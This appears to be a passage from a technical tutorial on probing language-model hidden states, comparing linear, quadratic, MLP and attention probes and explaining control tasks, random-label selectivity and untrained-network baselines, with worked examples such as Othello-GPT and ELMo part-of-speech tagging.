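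Quadratic probes also use products of coordinates. They solve the exclusive-or example because h₁h₂ is 1 when the coordinates agree and −1 when they differ. The bilinear probe that Hewitt and Liang used for dependency edges multiplies coordinates of one word's hidden state by coordinates of another's. A full quadratic probe has eight times as many parameters as the MLP in the table. A rank-1 quadratic probe multiplies only two weighted sums of the coordinates, which is enough to test whether two stored facts agree.

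An MLP with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous rule, but training may not find the right one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results varied with the random starting weights, particularly for nonlinear probes, so they trained many copies and used validation data to choose among them.

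Attention probes read many tokens at once. In the simplest version, a vector q determines how much each token counts, and a vector v scores it:

score = Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

A linear probe can also classify a whole text by averaging its scores over all the tokens, but in a long text the average can hide a short signal. If five tokens in 1,000 score 10 and the rest score −0.1, the average is about −0.05, so the probe classifies the text as negative. An attention probe can learn to give those five tokens most of the weight. Kramár and colleagues found that their attention probes gave too many false positives on long inputs, and got better results by keeping only the highest-scoring token for each head.

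In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) show that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which tokens it reads. They used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's eventual answers to four-option questions from part of the reasoning it writes before answering. Linear probes on one token's hidden state performed near chance at every layer, while attention probes over all the tokens so far succeeded. Boppana and colleagues explain that a single token is unlikely to encode the answer consistently at every point in a long text. The linear probes' failure therefore doesn't show that the model encodes its answer nonlinearly.

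### When a linear probe is loosely constrained

A linear probe can fit any labels if it has few enough training examples, as the Skip-Thought example showed. So a linear probe with 4,097 parameters may be less constrained than it seems next to an MLP with 1,049,089.

In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on a line. There are 2^N ways to give each point one of two labels. The number that a linear probe with a constant term can fit is:

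2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1. The proof adds the points one at a time. For each labelling of the earlier points that a flat boundary can fit, the new point can take at least one label. It can take either label if some boundary that fits the earlier points can also pass through the new one, since a slight shift puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one degree of freedom, so the formula for one dimension fewer counts these cases.

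The exclusive-or table has four points in two dimensions. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings, all except exclusive-or and its reverse.

Cover's count divided by 2^N is the fraction of labellings the probe can fit, and it equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin. With 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 training examples, this probability is 1, because 1,999 tosses can't give more than 4,096 heads. The probe can therefore fit every possible labelling. This holds up to 4,097 examples. At 8,194 examples the probe can fit exactly half of all labellings, and at 10,000 fewer than one in 10⁷⁰.

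The MLP has 256 times as many parameters as the linear probe, but they give it no advantage in fitting the 2,000 training labels, because the linear probe can already fit them all. The two probes differ in the rules they apply to new inputs. Memorization can raise even held-out accuracy if the same words appear in the training and held-out sets.

Collecting well over 8,194 examples would constrain the linear probe, as would reducing the hidden state to its 50 directions of greatest variation, found without using the labels. This reduction lowers the halfway point to 102 examples, so 2,000 would constrain the probe tightly. Weight decay also helps, because fitting arbitrary labels usually takes large weights. Real hidden states often lie close to a smaller subspace, where separating similar examples with different labels takes even larger weights.

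### Why the right form might be linear

Many researchers prefer linear probes because they expect networks to store information linearly. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides this linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that each concept lies along a single direction and that a hidden state is a sum of a few of many possible concepts. If both hold, and the directions don't overlap too much, a linear probe can read off any concept.

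Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, gives a reason to expect this. A network consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which can easily extract any combination of properties stored as directions. He adds that, under this framework, the model has already computed any feature that a linear probe can find. This doesn't hold for every linear result, as the example of detecting at least one plural word showed.

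A plain sum of concept vectors also can't record order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 have the same sum as those for 2, 7 and 1. They propose that networks bind each item to its position by multiplying every coordinate of the item's vector by every coordinate of the position's vector, and then add up the results. If the position vectors are linearly independent, one matrix multiplication can recover the item at a chosen position.

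When Zhang and McCoy replaced the hidden states of small networks with representations built in this way, the networks gave the correct output 99.97% of the time. In large language models, such representations explained at least 60% of the variation in the hidden states for simple sentences. Linear probes can therefore recover more than unordered lists. But in this scheme a linear probe can't, in general, determine whether two positions hold the same item, because that requires comparing them.

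*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a transformer's architecture forces features into linear form. The final layer of a language model computes word scores with a matrix, and attention heads also pass information through matrices. Saurez, Lee and Har prove that any feature decoded through such a linear step must occupy a subspace that stays the same across contexts. But their definition of a feature requires that a linear step can recover it, so the theorem describes how linearly decodable features are arranged and doesn't prove that a given property is linearly decodable.

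In one experiment, a small transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its usual linear output layer, reached about 95% accuracy on validation data. A linear probe on its hidden states reached only about 20%. With other random starting weights, some networks arranged the numbers in a circle, and linear probes worked on those. A network whose next step is nonlinear may therefore use a linear format, but it does not have to. MLP layers inside a transformer also take hidden states as input, so the case for linear probes is strongest at the output, where the next layer is usually linear.

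In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) argue that a probe family should work equally well if the hidden states are rotated, stretched or shifted, because their coordinates are partly arbitrary. A designer could change the final hidden states in any of these ways and adjust the output layer so that every output stays the same. Conversely, Lee and Kondor prove that if two networks with linear output layers always produce the same output scores, then, under mild conditions, their final hidden states differ only by such a change.

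They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, in which adding two probes' scores or scaling one probe's score gives the score of another probe in the family. The only nonzero families of continuous scores that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to a fixed degree, such as linear probes (degree 1) and quadratic probes (degree 2). The argument therefore gives no reason to stop at linear probes, and it strictly applies only to the final layer.

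MLPs with 256 hidden units also keep their form when the coordinates change, because the first weight matrix can compensate for the change. They fail the other requirement, since the sum of two can need 512 units. Several ways of restricting a linear probe depend on the coordinates, though limiting its rank does not. Stretching the coordinates changes the weight decay penalty and the rule that a difference of means produces. A rotation can spread a property stored in one neuron across all of them, so sparse probes are best suited to places where the individual coordinates have a role in the computation, as neurons do when each passes through its own nonlinear function.

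### Days and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues challenged the claim that every concept is a single direction. They looked for features that rotating and shifting the coordinates could not split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They grouped the learned features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild hidden states from a few active features, and found that the days of the week lie in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The months also form a circle. They call these features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, though not along a single line.

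A linear probe can often read a circular feature, such as the days of the week arranged around a circle. It can give each of the seven days a direction pointing from the center toward that day, and the correct day will get the highest score. A probe restricted to a single weighted sum projects the circle onto a line, where days on opposite arcs can overlap.

When a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, whether a linear probe can read a yes/no property depends on which days share the property. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a linear probe can separate Saturday and Sunday from the rest, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. By Cover's formula, a straight line can produce 44 of the 128 possible labellings of seven points in a plane. These are the labellings that put each label on one unbroken run of days. The other 84 need a nonlinear probe, unless the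 network also stores the grouping outside the circle.

A circle drawn through seven points may also include values that the network doesn't represent. Engels and colleagues reported that adding an early or late time of day moved a weekday's hidden state toward that of a neighboring day, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that gave a clock time and a day. The time moved the hidden state by at most 6.30°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the hidden state along the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted. In natural text, the hidden states formed seven clusters with little between them. A probe that classifies seven days therefore fits this evidence better than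 one that predicts a continuous angle.

The network may also compute in a different format from the one a probe finds. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that these models use them to add days and months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B solves problems such as "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition it uses for numbers and then converts the sum back to a circular form in late layers. A probe on those layers could find the circle perfectly and still reveal little about how the model got the answer.

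### Othello-GPT: a failure caused by the labels

Othello is a two-player board game on an 8 × 8 board. Each move places a disc and flips any of the opponent's discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the player's color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model had eight layers and a hidden state of 512 numbers. Its training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions or rules, yet it learned to predict a legal next move in all but 0.01% of cases.

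To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, modestly better than the 26.7% or more on an untrained copy of the network. MLP probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with at least 25.4% on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

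They also edited the hidden states until the MLP probe's output for a square changed, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This was good evidence that the probe had found something the model used, but it left the format of the representation uncertain. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted that the probe was computing colors from a simpler, linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's authors, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

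Nanda found a neuron in layer 5 that responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. The model plays both sides, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg therefore relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" and trained linear probes again.

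| Probe and labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP: black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The linear probe with the new labels made fewer errors than the MLP with the old ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found nearly the same accuracies, from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% in later ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

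The original linear probe failed because a disc's color is an exclusive-or of two facts. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when st = 1 and white when st = −1. The network stores s as a direction, so the color that direction indicates switches after every move. A linear probe can't undo the switch, though it can still tell which squares are empty. Nanda suspects that the MLP probe extracted both facts and combined them. In support, he found that a linear probe trained only on odd or only on even moves distinguished black from white almost perfectly. It also worked reasonably well on the other moves once he flipped its answers.

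The linear probes correctly showed that no weighted sum gave the absolute color, and the MLP probes correctly showed that the hidden states determined it. But the researchers were wrong to conclude that the model had no linear representation of the board, because they had tested only one way of describing it. When a constrained probe fails and a more flexible one succeeds, it is worth splitting the data by another variable, such as whose turn it is, and fitting a linear probe to each part. If those probes succeed with different or reversed weights, the flexible probe has probably been combining two simpler properties.

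Relabelling also gives researchers more chances to find a linear result by luck, so the new description needs independent support. Nanda and colleagues got it by adding the "mine" and "yours" directions to the hidden states to flip a disc. The model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors against the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 0.12 for edits based on the MLP probe and 2.72 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues also warn that whether a representation counts as linear depends on the quantity one chooses. A neuron that stores the square of a distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation, represents that square linearly but the distance itself nonlinearly.

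### Linear and nonlinear probes on recent models

Recent comparisons usually find little benefit from an MLP. *MedProb* (2026) probed vision-language models, which take both images and text, on medical questions. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, accuracy was 81.3% with a linear probe and 80.9% with an MLP. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 81.4% and 81.6%. *MedProb* concludes that the relevant clinical knowledge is largely linear. But for Qwen3-VL-8B, the MLP's macro-F1, a score that gives rare and common answers equal weight, was 11 points lower than the linear probe's. An MLP can closely approximate a linear probe, so a drop that large suggests the MLP was poorly trained, which makes the comparison a weak test for nonlinear information.

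*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) gives a clearer example of a higher-capacity probe doing worse. It probed CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for spatial relations. On a baseline of word counts, without any hidden states, a linear probe scored 0.359 on the paper's own measure and an MLP with two hidden layers scored 0.218. On CLIP's hidden states, the MLP extracted more than the linear probe in early layers, but this advantage was gone by layer 10.

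*Refit the Probe* (2026), which tested networks on tasks such as matching brackets, found the same dependence on depth. At the layers where linear probes could read the property, an MLP improved accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points. The exception was the first layer of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, where the gain on bracket matching was about 6 points. Yang, Jian and colleagues used linear probes in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) to test whether models track which way an observer is facing. MLP probes had led them to the same conclusions in preliminary experiments.

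A nonlinear probe can help much more when the property is a relation between two things. Lee and Kondor probed Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes, for agreement between tokens. A rank-1 quadratic probe beat a linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points in AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. As with exclusive-or, the quadratic probe may have made the comparison itself.

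These results support a linear probe with weight decay as the first choice for reading a single attribute from the middle or late layers. They are weaker evidence that nonlinear information is rare, because most of the comparisons were secondary checks in studies built around linear probes. To rule out nonlinear information, a researcher should tune the MLP separately, train it from several initializations, and also try a quadratic probe if the property involves a comparison.

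## Testing a probe with random labels and untrained networks

Cover's count shows that even a linear probe can memorize its training labels. Two checks estimate how much of a probe's accuracy could come from its own learning. One trains the same probe on random labels, and the other trains it on the hidden states of an untrained network.

### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the sentences and the label set of the real task but replace the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure has four steps:

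1. List every distinct word in the corpus. Linguists call these word types, and each occurrence of a type is a token.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type. Hewitt and Liang draw tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so common tags stay common.
3. Relabel every token, in training and test sentences alike, with the tag drawn for its type.
4. Train a new probe with the same form and settings on these labels, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

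If the random draw gives "run" the adjective tag, "run" keeps that tag in both "they run" and "a long run". Context doesn't help predict the tag, and neither do the tags of similar words, because each word's tag is drawn independently. The probe has to identify the word from the hidden state and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random-label task.

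A probe can only guess the random label of a word that was absent from the training set, so the ceiling on control accuracy is the share of test tokens whose words occur in that set, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If the training set contains the words for 97% of test tokens and guessing gets 10% of the others right, the ceiling is 97.3%. On the real task, context and spelling can reveal the tag of a new word. A probe that memorized the random label of every training word and also tagged every real token correctly would have a selectivity of 2.7 points, so a small positive selectivity is little evidence that a probe can't memorize labels.

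Hewitt and Liang's second control task was for dependency edges, where a word's label is the position of the word it attaches to. The possible labels depend on the length of the sentence, so Hewitt and Liang gave each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. Guessing among three rules is much easier than guessing among 45 tags, so it is unwise to compare selectivity on dependency edges with selectivity on parts of speech.

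### What the control tasks showed about ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo's first contextual layer on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences that linguists annotated by hand. They measured accuracy on the development set, and their probes had no regularization by default. The table gives accuracies in percent for linear and bilinear probes and for MLPs with one hidden layer. Dropout, one of the limits they tried, sets a random share of the values to zero at each training step.

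| Task | Probe | Setting | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | | Dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| | MLP | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | | Dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
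| | | Dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | | Weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| | MLP | Default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | | Dropout 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | | Weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The text of Hewitt and Liang's paper gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe, but their table lists that figure for a dropout of 0.4. The default accuracies of 89.0 and 82.4 give a selectivity of 6.6.

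On part-of-speech tagging, the default MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's greater expressivity may explain the small gain on the real task. Its accuracy on the random labels shows that it could have memorized word types, but not that it did so on the real task.

Control accuracy can also understate how much a probe could memorize on the real task. Words with similar vectors often share a part of speech, so a probe can store their real tags using less capacity than random ones would need. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) gave each word the tag it most often had in the training data. This lookup table scored 89.9% on the same treebank, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe on random labels.

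Negative selectivity means that the probe learned the random labels better than the real ones, but the hidden states may still carry a lot of information about the property. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two Pythia models at 19 points during training. Selectivity was negative at every point for two properties, a word's depth in the syntax tree and the length of its dependency arc. Both depend more on context than on the word itself, whereas a linear probe can easily learn the random labels by identifying each word. Yet selectivity on both properties rose steadily during training, which suggests that the models were learning something relevant to them.

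High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeds by memorizing word types. Barez and colleagues also take it as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. But a probe that can't memorize random labels may still compute the property from simpler features, as the linear probe did when it detected whether at least one of two words was plural.

The MLP's tendency to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural may be another such case. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined a plural-looking ending with signs of a proper name. If so, it applied a general rule, which random labels for each word measure only indirectly.

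### Which limits reduce memorization

Reducing the size of the probe worked well for parts of speech. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the MLP lost 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 12.2 on the control. The linear probe, when limited to rank 10, lost 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control. An MLP for dependency edges needed about 50 hidden units to remain accurate.

Smaller training sets made probes more selective for parts of speech but not for dependency edges. Weight decay was more useful for dependency edges, but only at certain strengths. Hewitt and Liang tried four weight decay strengths from 0.01 to 10 and warn that finding a selective MLP requires a search. Stopping training early had little effect on selectivity for parts of speech but improved it for MLPs on dependency edges.

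Dropout was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, but it did not reliably make MLPs more selective. In part-of-speech tagging, a dropout rate of 0.4 slightly raised the MLP's accuracy on the random labels. This may be because an MLP with 1,000 hidden units can store the same association in many of them, so dropping some at random does little harm.

The same dropout rate worked much better for the bilinear probe, raising its accuracy by 1.4 points and its selectivity by 10.1 points. The resulting selectivity was more than twice that of the weight-decay setting Hewitt and Liang chose by hand. Their results are therefore a reason to distrust dropout in MLPs but not in all probes.

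Tuning an MLP probe for selectivity can also remove its advantage in accuracy. With weight decay, the MLP for dependency edges was slightly less accurate than the bilinear probe (90.5% against 91.0%) and less selective. An MLP with two hidden layers of 50 units was more accurate, at 92.8%, but its selectivity was only 3.0, so it is less clear whether the extra 1.8 points come from the representation or from the probe's own learning.

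### Comparing layers

A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% from its second. Several earlier studies had also found higher accuracy at the first layer. Selectivity, however, was higher at the second layer (31.4) than at the first (26.0).

The whole gain came from the control task, where accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify words and use them to predict tags. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better. The gain in selectivity doesn't show that the second layer represents them better either, since a layer could become more selective just by making words harder to identify. Conditional probing later supported part of Hewitt and Liang's explanation,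 since it removed about half of the apparent decline between the two layers.

Dividing by a control score instead of subtracting it creates a similar problem. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed language models for the locations and populations of places. They reported one minus the ratio of the probe's error on the real values to its error on randomly permuted ones. With a linear probe for country populations, GPT-2 had the best score of six models, at 0.372, even though its error on the real values was the largest, because its error on the permuted values was unusually high. Papers should therefore report real and control scores separately, so that readers can see which one changed.

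### Untrained networks as a baseline

Unlike a control task, which changes the labels, the other check keeps the labels and replaces the trained network with a copy whose weights are still random. Zhang and Bowman used this baseline to study LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and update a summary of what they have read so far. They trained LSTMs on language modeling, translation and two other tasks, then fitted MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units to the hidden states of these LSTMs and of untrained ones.

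The table shows part-of-speech accuracy, in percent, at the first LSTM layer. The trained network is a pair of language models, one reading forward and one backward, that learned from 63 million sentences.

| Probe's training data | Untrained | Trained | Most frequent tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

With all the data, the probe on the untrained network came within 3 points of the probe on the trained one and beat the lookup table. An untrained LSTM still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbors, and Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recovering the neighbors and memorizing which combinations went with which tags. This works only if the data contain many combinations. With 1% of the data, the probe on the untrained network fell 20 points behind the probe on the trained one and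 did worse than the lookup table.

Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging can't come from encoding nearby words more accurately.

A very large training set for the probe can hide what a network has learned, because it gives the probe enough examples to learn the task from whatever the hidden states preserve. Repeating the baseline comparison with 10% and 1% of the data takes little extra effort and is more informative than a single score.

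Hewitt and Liang ran both checks on ELMo. Their untrained baseline used ELMo's trained word vectors with random weights in the LSTM that combines them. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the baseline and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, while an MLP scored 97.1% and 97.0%. The linear probe's selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 on the baseline and 31.4 on the second layer, so the trained layer gave the probe less opportunity to rely on word identity for a similar accuracy. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might have missed this difference and concluded that the layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

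Researchers should state which weights they left random. Hewitt and Liang's baseline kept what ELMo had learned about individual words, so the comparison isolates what ELMo learned about context. If every weight is random, the comparison includes everything the network learned, and the gap in accuracy will usually be larger.

### When the two checks disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested a method on which the two checks gave opposite results. Their method has no separate classifier. For part-of-speech tagging, it places 200 learned vectors before the input, and GPT-2 predicts a symbol that stands for the tag. Training adjusts these vectors but not the network's weights. They compared the method with an MLP and a linear probe, both on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

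| Probe | Trained, real | Trained, control | Selectivity | Untrained, real | Untrained, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58% on the real task. Prompting scores barely higher when the network is untrained, which suggests that it can learn almost nothing without a trained network. But prompting also has the highest accuracy on the control task and therefore the lowest selectivity.

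Li and colleagues blame the control task, which they argue relies on the assumption that the representation can't contain random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe. If that assumption were true, control accuracy would not depend on which network the probe reads. But control accuracy for the prompting probe fell from 74.48% to 7.66% when the network's weights were random, and it fell for the other two probes as well.

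They are right that control accuracy depends on the representation. The hidden states don't contain the random labels, but they do contain each word's identity, which the probe needs to look up the label. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers relies on the same fact. A control accuracy measured on one layer or network can't be used for another, and it isn't consistently higher or lower for untrained networks. The linear probe memorized more from Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline than from ELMo's first layer (75.7% against 71.2%), but Li and colleagues' probes memorized less from untrained GPT-2.

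These results do not show that the prompting method has low capacity. Its score of 74.48% with random labels shows that 200 learned vectors, acting through the layers of a trained network, can attach arbitrary labels to many words. It may fail on the untrained network only because the vectors need working layers to act through. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and concede that the vectors could learn the real task by themselves. A low score with random weights is therefore weak evidence that a method has low capacity if it runs through the network's own layers.

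Pimentel and colleagues' control functions simplify the hidden states instead of using random labels, and description length directly penalizes the probe for what it has to learn. Neither method directly measures how well a probe can memorize words, so a control task is still useful for that narrower purpose.

### Choosing what gets one random label

A control task tests memorization only if items that share a random label appear in both the training and test data. Barez and colleagues briefly describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without mentioning this condition, and some recent controls don't meet it.

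*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes to assign one of three labels describing the evidence available to a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. Across 13 models, accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91. When the labels were shuffled among the examples, accuracy averaged 0.332, and the paper concludes that the probes were not simply separating arbitrary classes. But shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new examples, so a probe of any capacity would score about a third on those examples. Shuffling can therefore reveal a fault in the evaluation, but not how much a probe memorizes.

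The control that Liétard and colleagues used when probing for whether two countries share a border has the same limitation. They permuted the labels ten times and got accuracies of 0.49 to 0.52, so their selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 are just accuracy above chance. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer letter, which looks more like Hewitt and Liang's design. But if each question occurs only once in the data, a fixed letter is no easier to predict on held-out questions than a shuffled one.

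Wang and colleagues describe a case where the training and test sets share no types. They probed for statistics of word sequences, such as how often one token follows another, and put each sequence in only one of the two sets. The control probe could not predict values for unseen sequences. Its R², the share of variation its predictions explain, was negative, meaning it did worse than always predicting the average. Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the score on the real task. Memorizing whole sequences can't help on the test set with such a split, so the real score needs no correction for it.

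### Controls for positions in a chain of thought

Probes on current language models often read many hidden states from one long text, and a state's position in the text may predict its label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks to this problem in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took a hidden state from each token of a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) and substituted that state for the last hidden state of a prompt that asked for the answer alone. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. A linear probe had to predict this label from the state.

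States early in the chain are recovering more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating a state's position and predicting the usual outcome at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes for each task and layer, using the weight penalty they had chosen for the real probe.

The first control, called the origin control, gives all states at a position the same random label, in proportions that match the real success rate. It uses Hewitt and Liang's design with positions instead of word types. Token 20 has the same label in every chain, so the probe can succeed by recognizing positions and memorizing their labels.

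The second, the within-position control, shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. If 30% of the states at token 20 are labeled as recovering, 30% still are after the shuffle, but the labels now fall on randomly chosen questions. The control probe can then learn only the success rate at each position. If the real probe also used only that rate, the two would score about the same.

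The table shows the average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks, where 0.5 is chance. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe only on questions that were not in its training data.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can memorize labels for positions to some extent. The within-position control gives a closer estimate of how much position contributes to the real score, and that contribution is small. The real probe scored higher than this control on every task with both models. The smallest margin was 0.042, for Qwen on questions about causes, where the real AUROC was only 0.524, slightly below the origin control.

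Shuffling within positions also breaks the link between states in the same chain. If some questions are easier than others, many states from the easier questions will be recovering, and a probe could score well by recognizing those questions. This control would not detect that, because it makes the outcome at each position independent of the question.

*Refit the Probe* studied small networks on tasks that give every position in a sequence a label, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For its control, it moved each sequence's full list of labels to another sequence, so the labels kept a realistic order but no longer matched the input. Over ten shuffles and three copies of each network, control accuracy stayed at the level of guessing the most common label for each position, which was 50% for the odd-or-even task. Probes trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%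 on that task. The control rules out position and typical label patterns as explanations, but because it breaks the labels' link to the particular sequence, it doesn't show which features of the sequence the probe reads.

### Designing a control for a whole sentence or text

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a part-of-speech control for six African languages. They decided that word-level controls don't apply to classifying news articles by topic, so they compared the topic probes with an untrained LSTM instead. For names of people and places, which can span several words, they used copies of each language model with random weights.

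An untrained network is a sensible baseline for such tasks, but a control task is possible too if the texts have something in common that a probe could memorize. Suppose that a probe predicts whether a product review is positive, and the data contain 20 reviews of each of 200 products. Good products get mostly positive reviews, so a probe could recognize the product and recall its usual label. A control for this would work as follows:

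1. Group the reviews by product, and make sure that each product has reviews in both the training and test sets.
2. Draw "positive" or "negative" at random for each product, at the real frequencies, and give that label to all its reviews.
3. Train the same probe with the same settings and compare its accuracy on the two sets of labels.
4. Repeat with several random draws, and report the average and the spread.

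If the probe scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on the random ones, it can identify products well enough that memorizing them could explain much of its success. A score of 53% on the random labels would make that explanation unlikely. Repeating the random draw matters most when there are few groups. With five products, each with reviews that all share one label, and two equally likely labels, on average one draw in 16 will exactly match the real labels or reverse them.

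The same steps work for other groups, such as the template that generated a sentence, the person it mentions or the dataset it came from. Each control tests only the grouping that the researcher thought of. A useful second test is to put all the reviews of a product in either the training set or the test set, so that knowledge of individual products can't help. A large fall in accuracy on the real labels would suggest that the probe had been relying on that knowledge.

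Random labels also remove any real connection between surface features and the property, so researchers need another baseline to measure it. Wang and colleagues probed for whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In their control, the last token before the verb determined which random label an example received. They also tested a rule that predicts whichever verb form most often followed that token in the training data. This rule was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common form.

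The rule may do so well because the sentences chosen all had at least one distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet". If the distracting noun has the opposite number to the subject, a singular noun just before the verb suggests a plural verb. A probe with 85% accuracy on these sentences might have learned only this rule, however high its selectivity.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a similar baseline for properties of short written scenarios. To measure how much the surface of the text reveals about these properties, it trained a classifier only on the frequencies of sequences of three to five characters, without hidden states. It also shuffled the training labels, and compressed the hidden states into 64 random combinations of their coordinates. The paper notes that the compressed states still contain information about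 the property, so they are not a chance baseline. It also left whole types of scenario out of the training data, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognizing familiar events.

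## Scoring accuracy and complexity together

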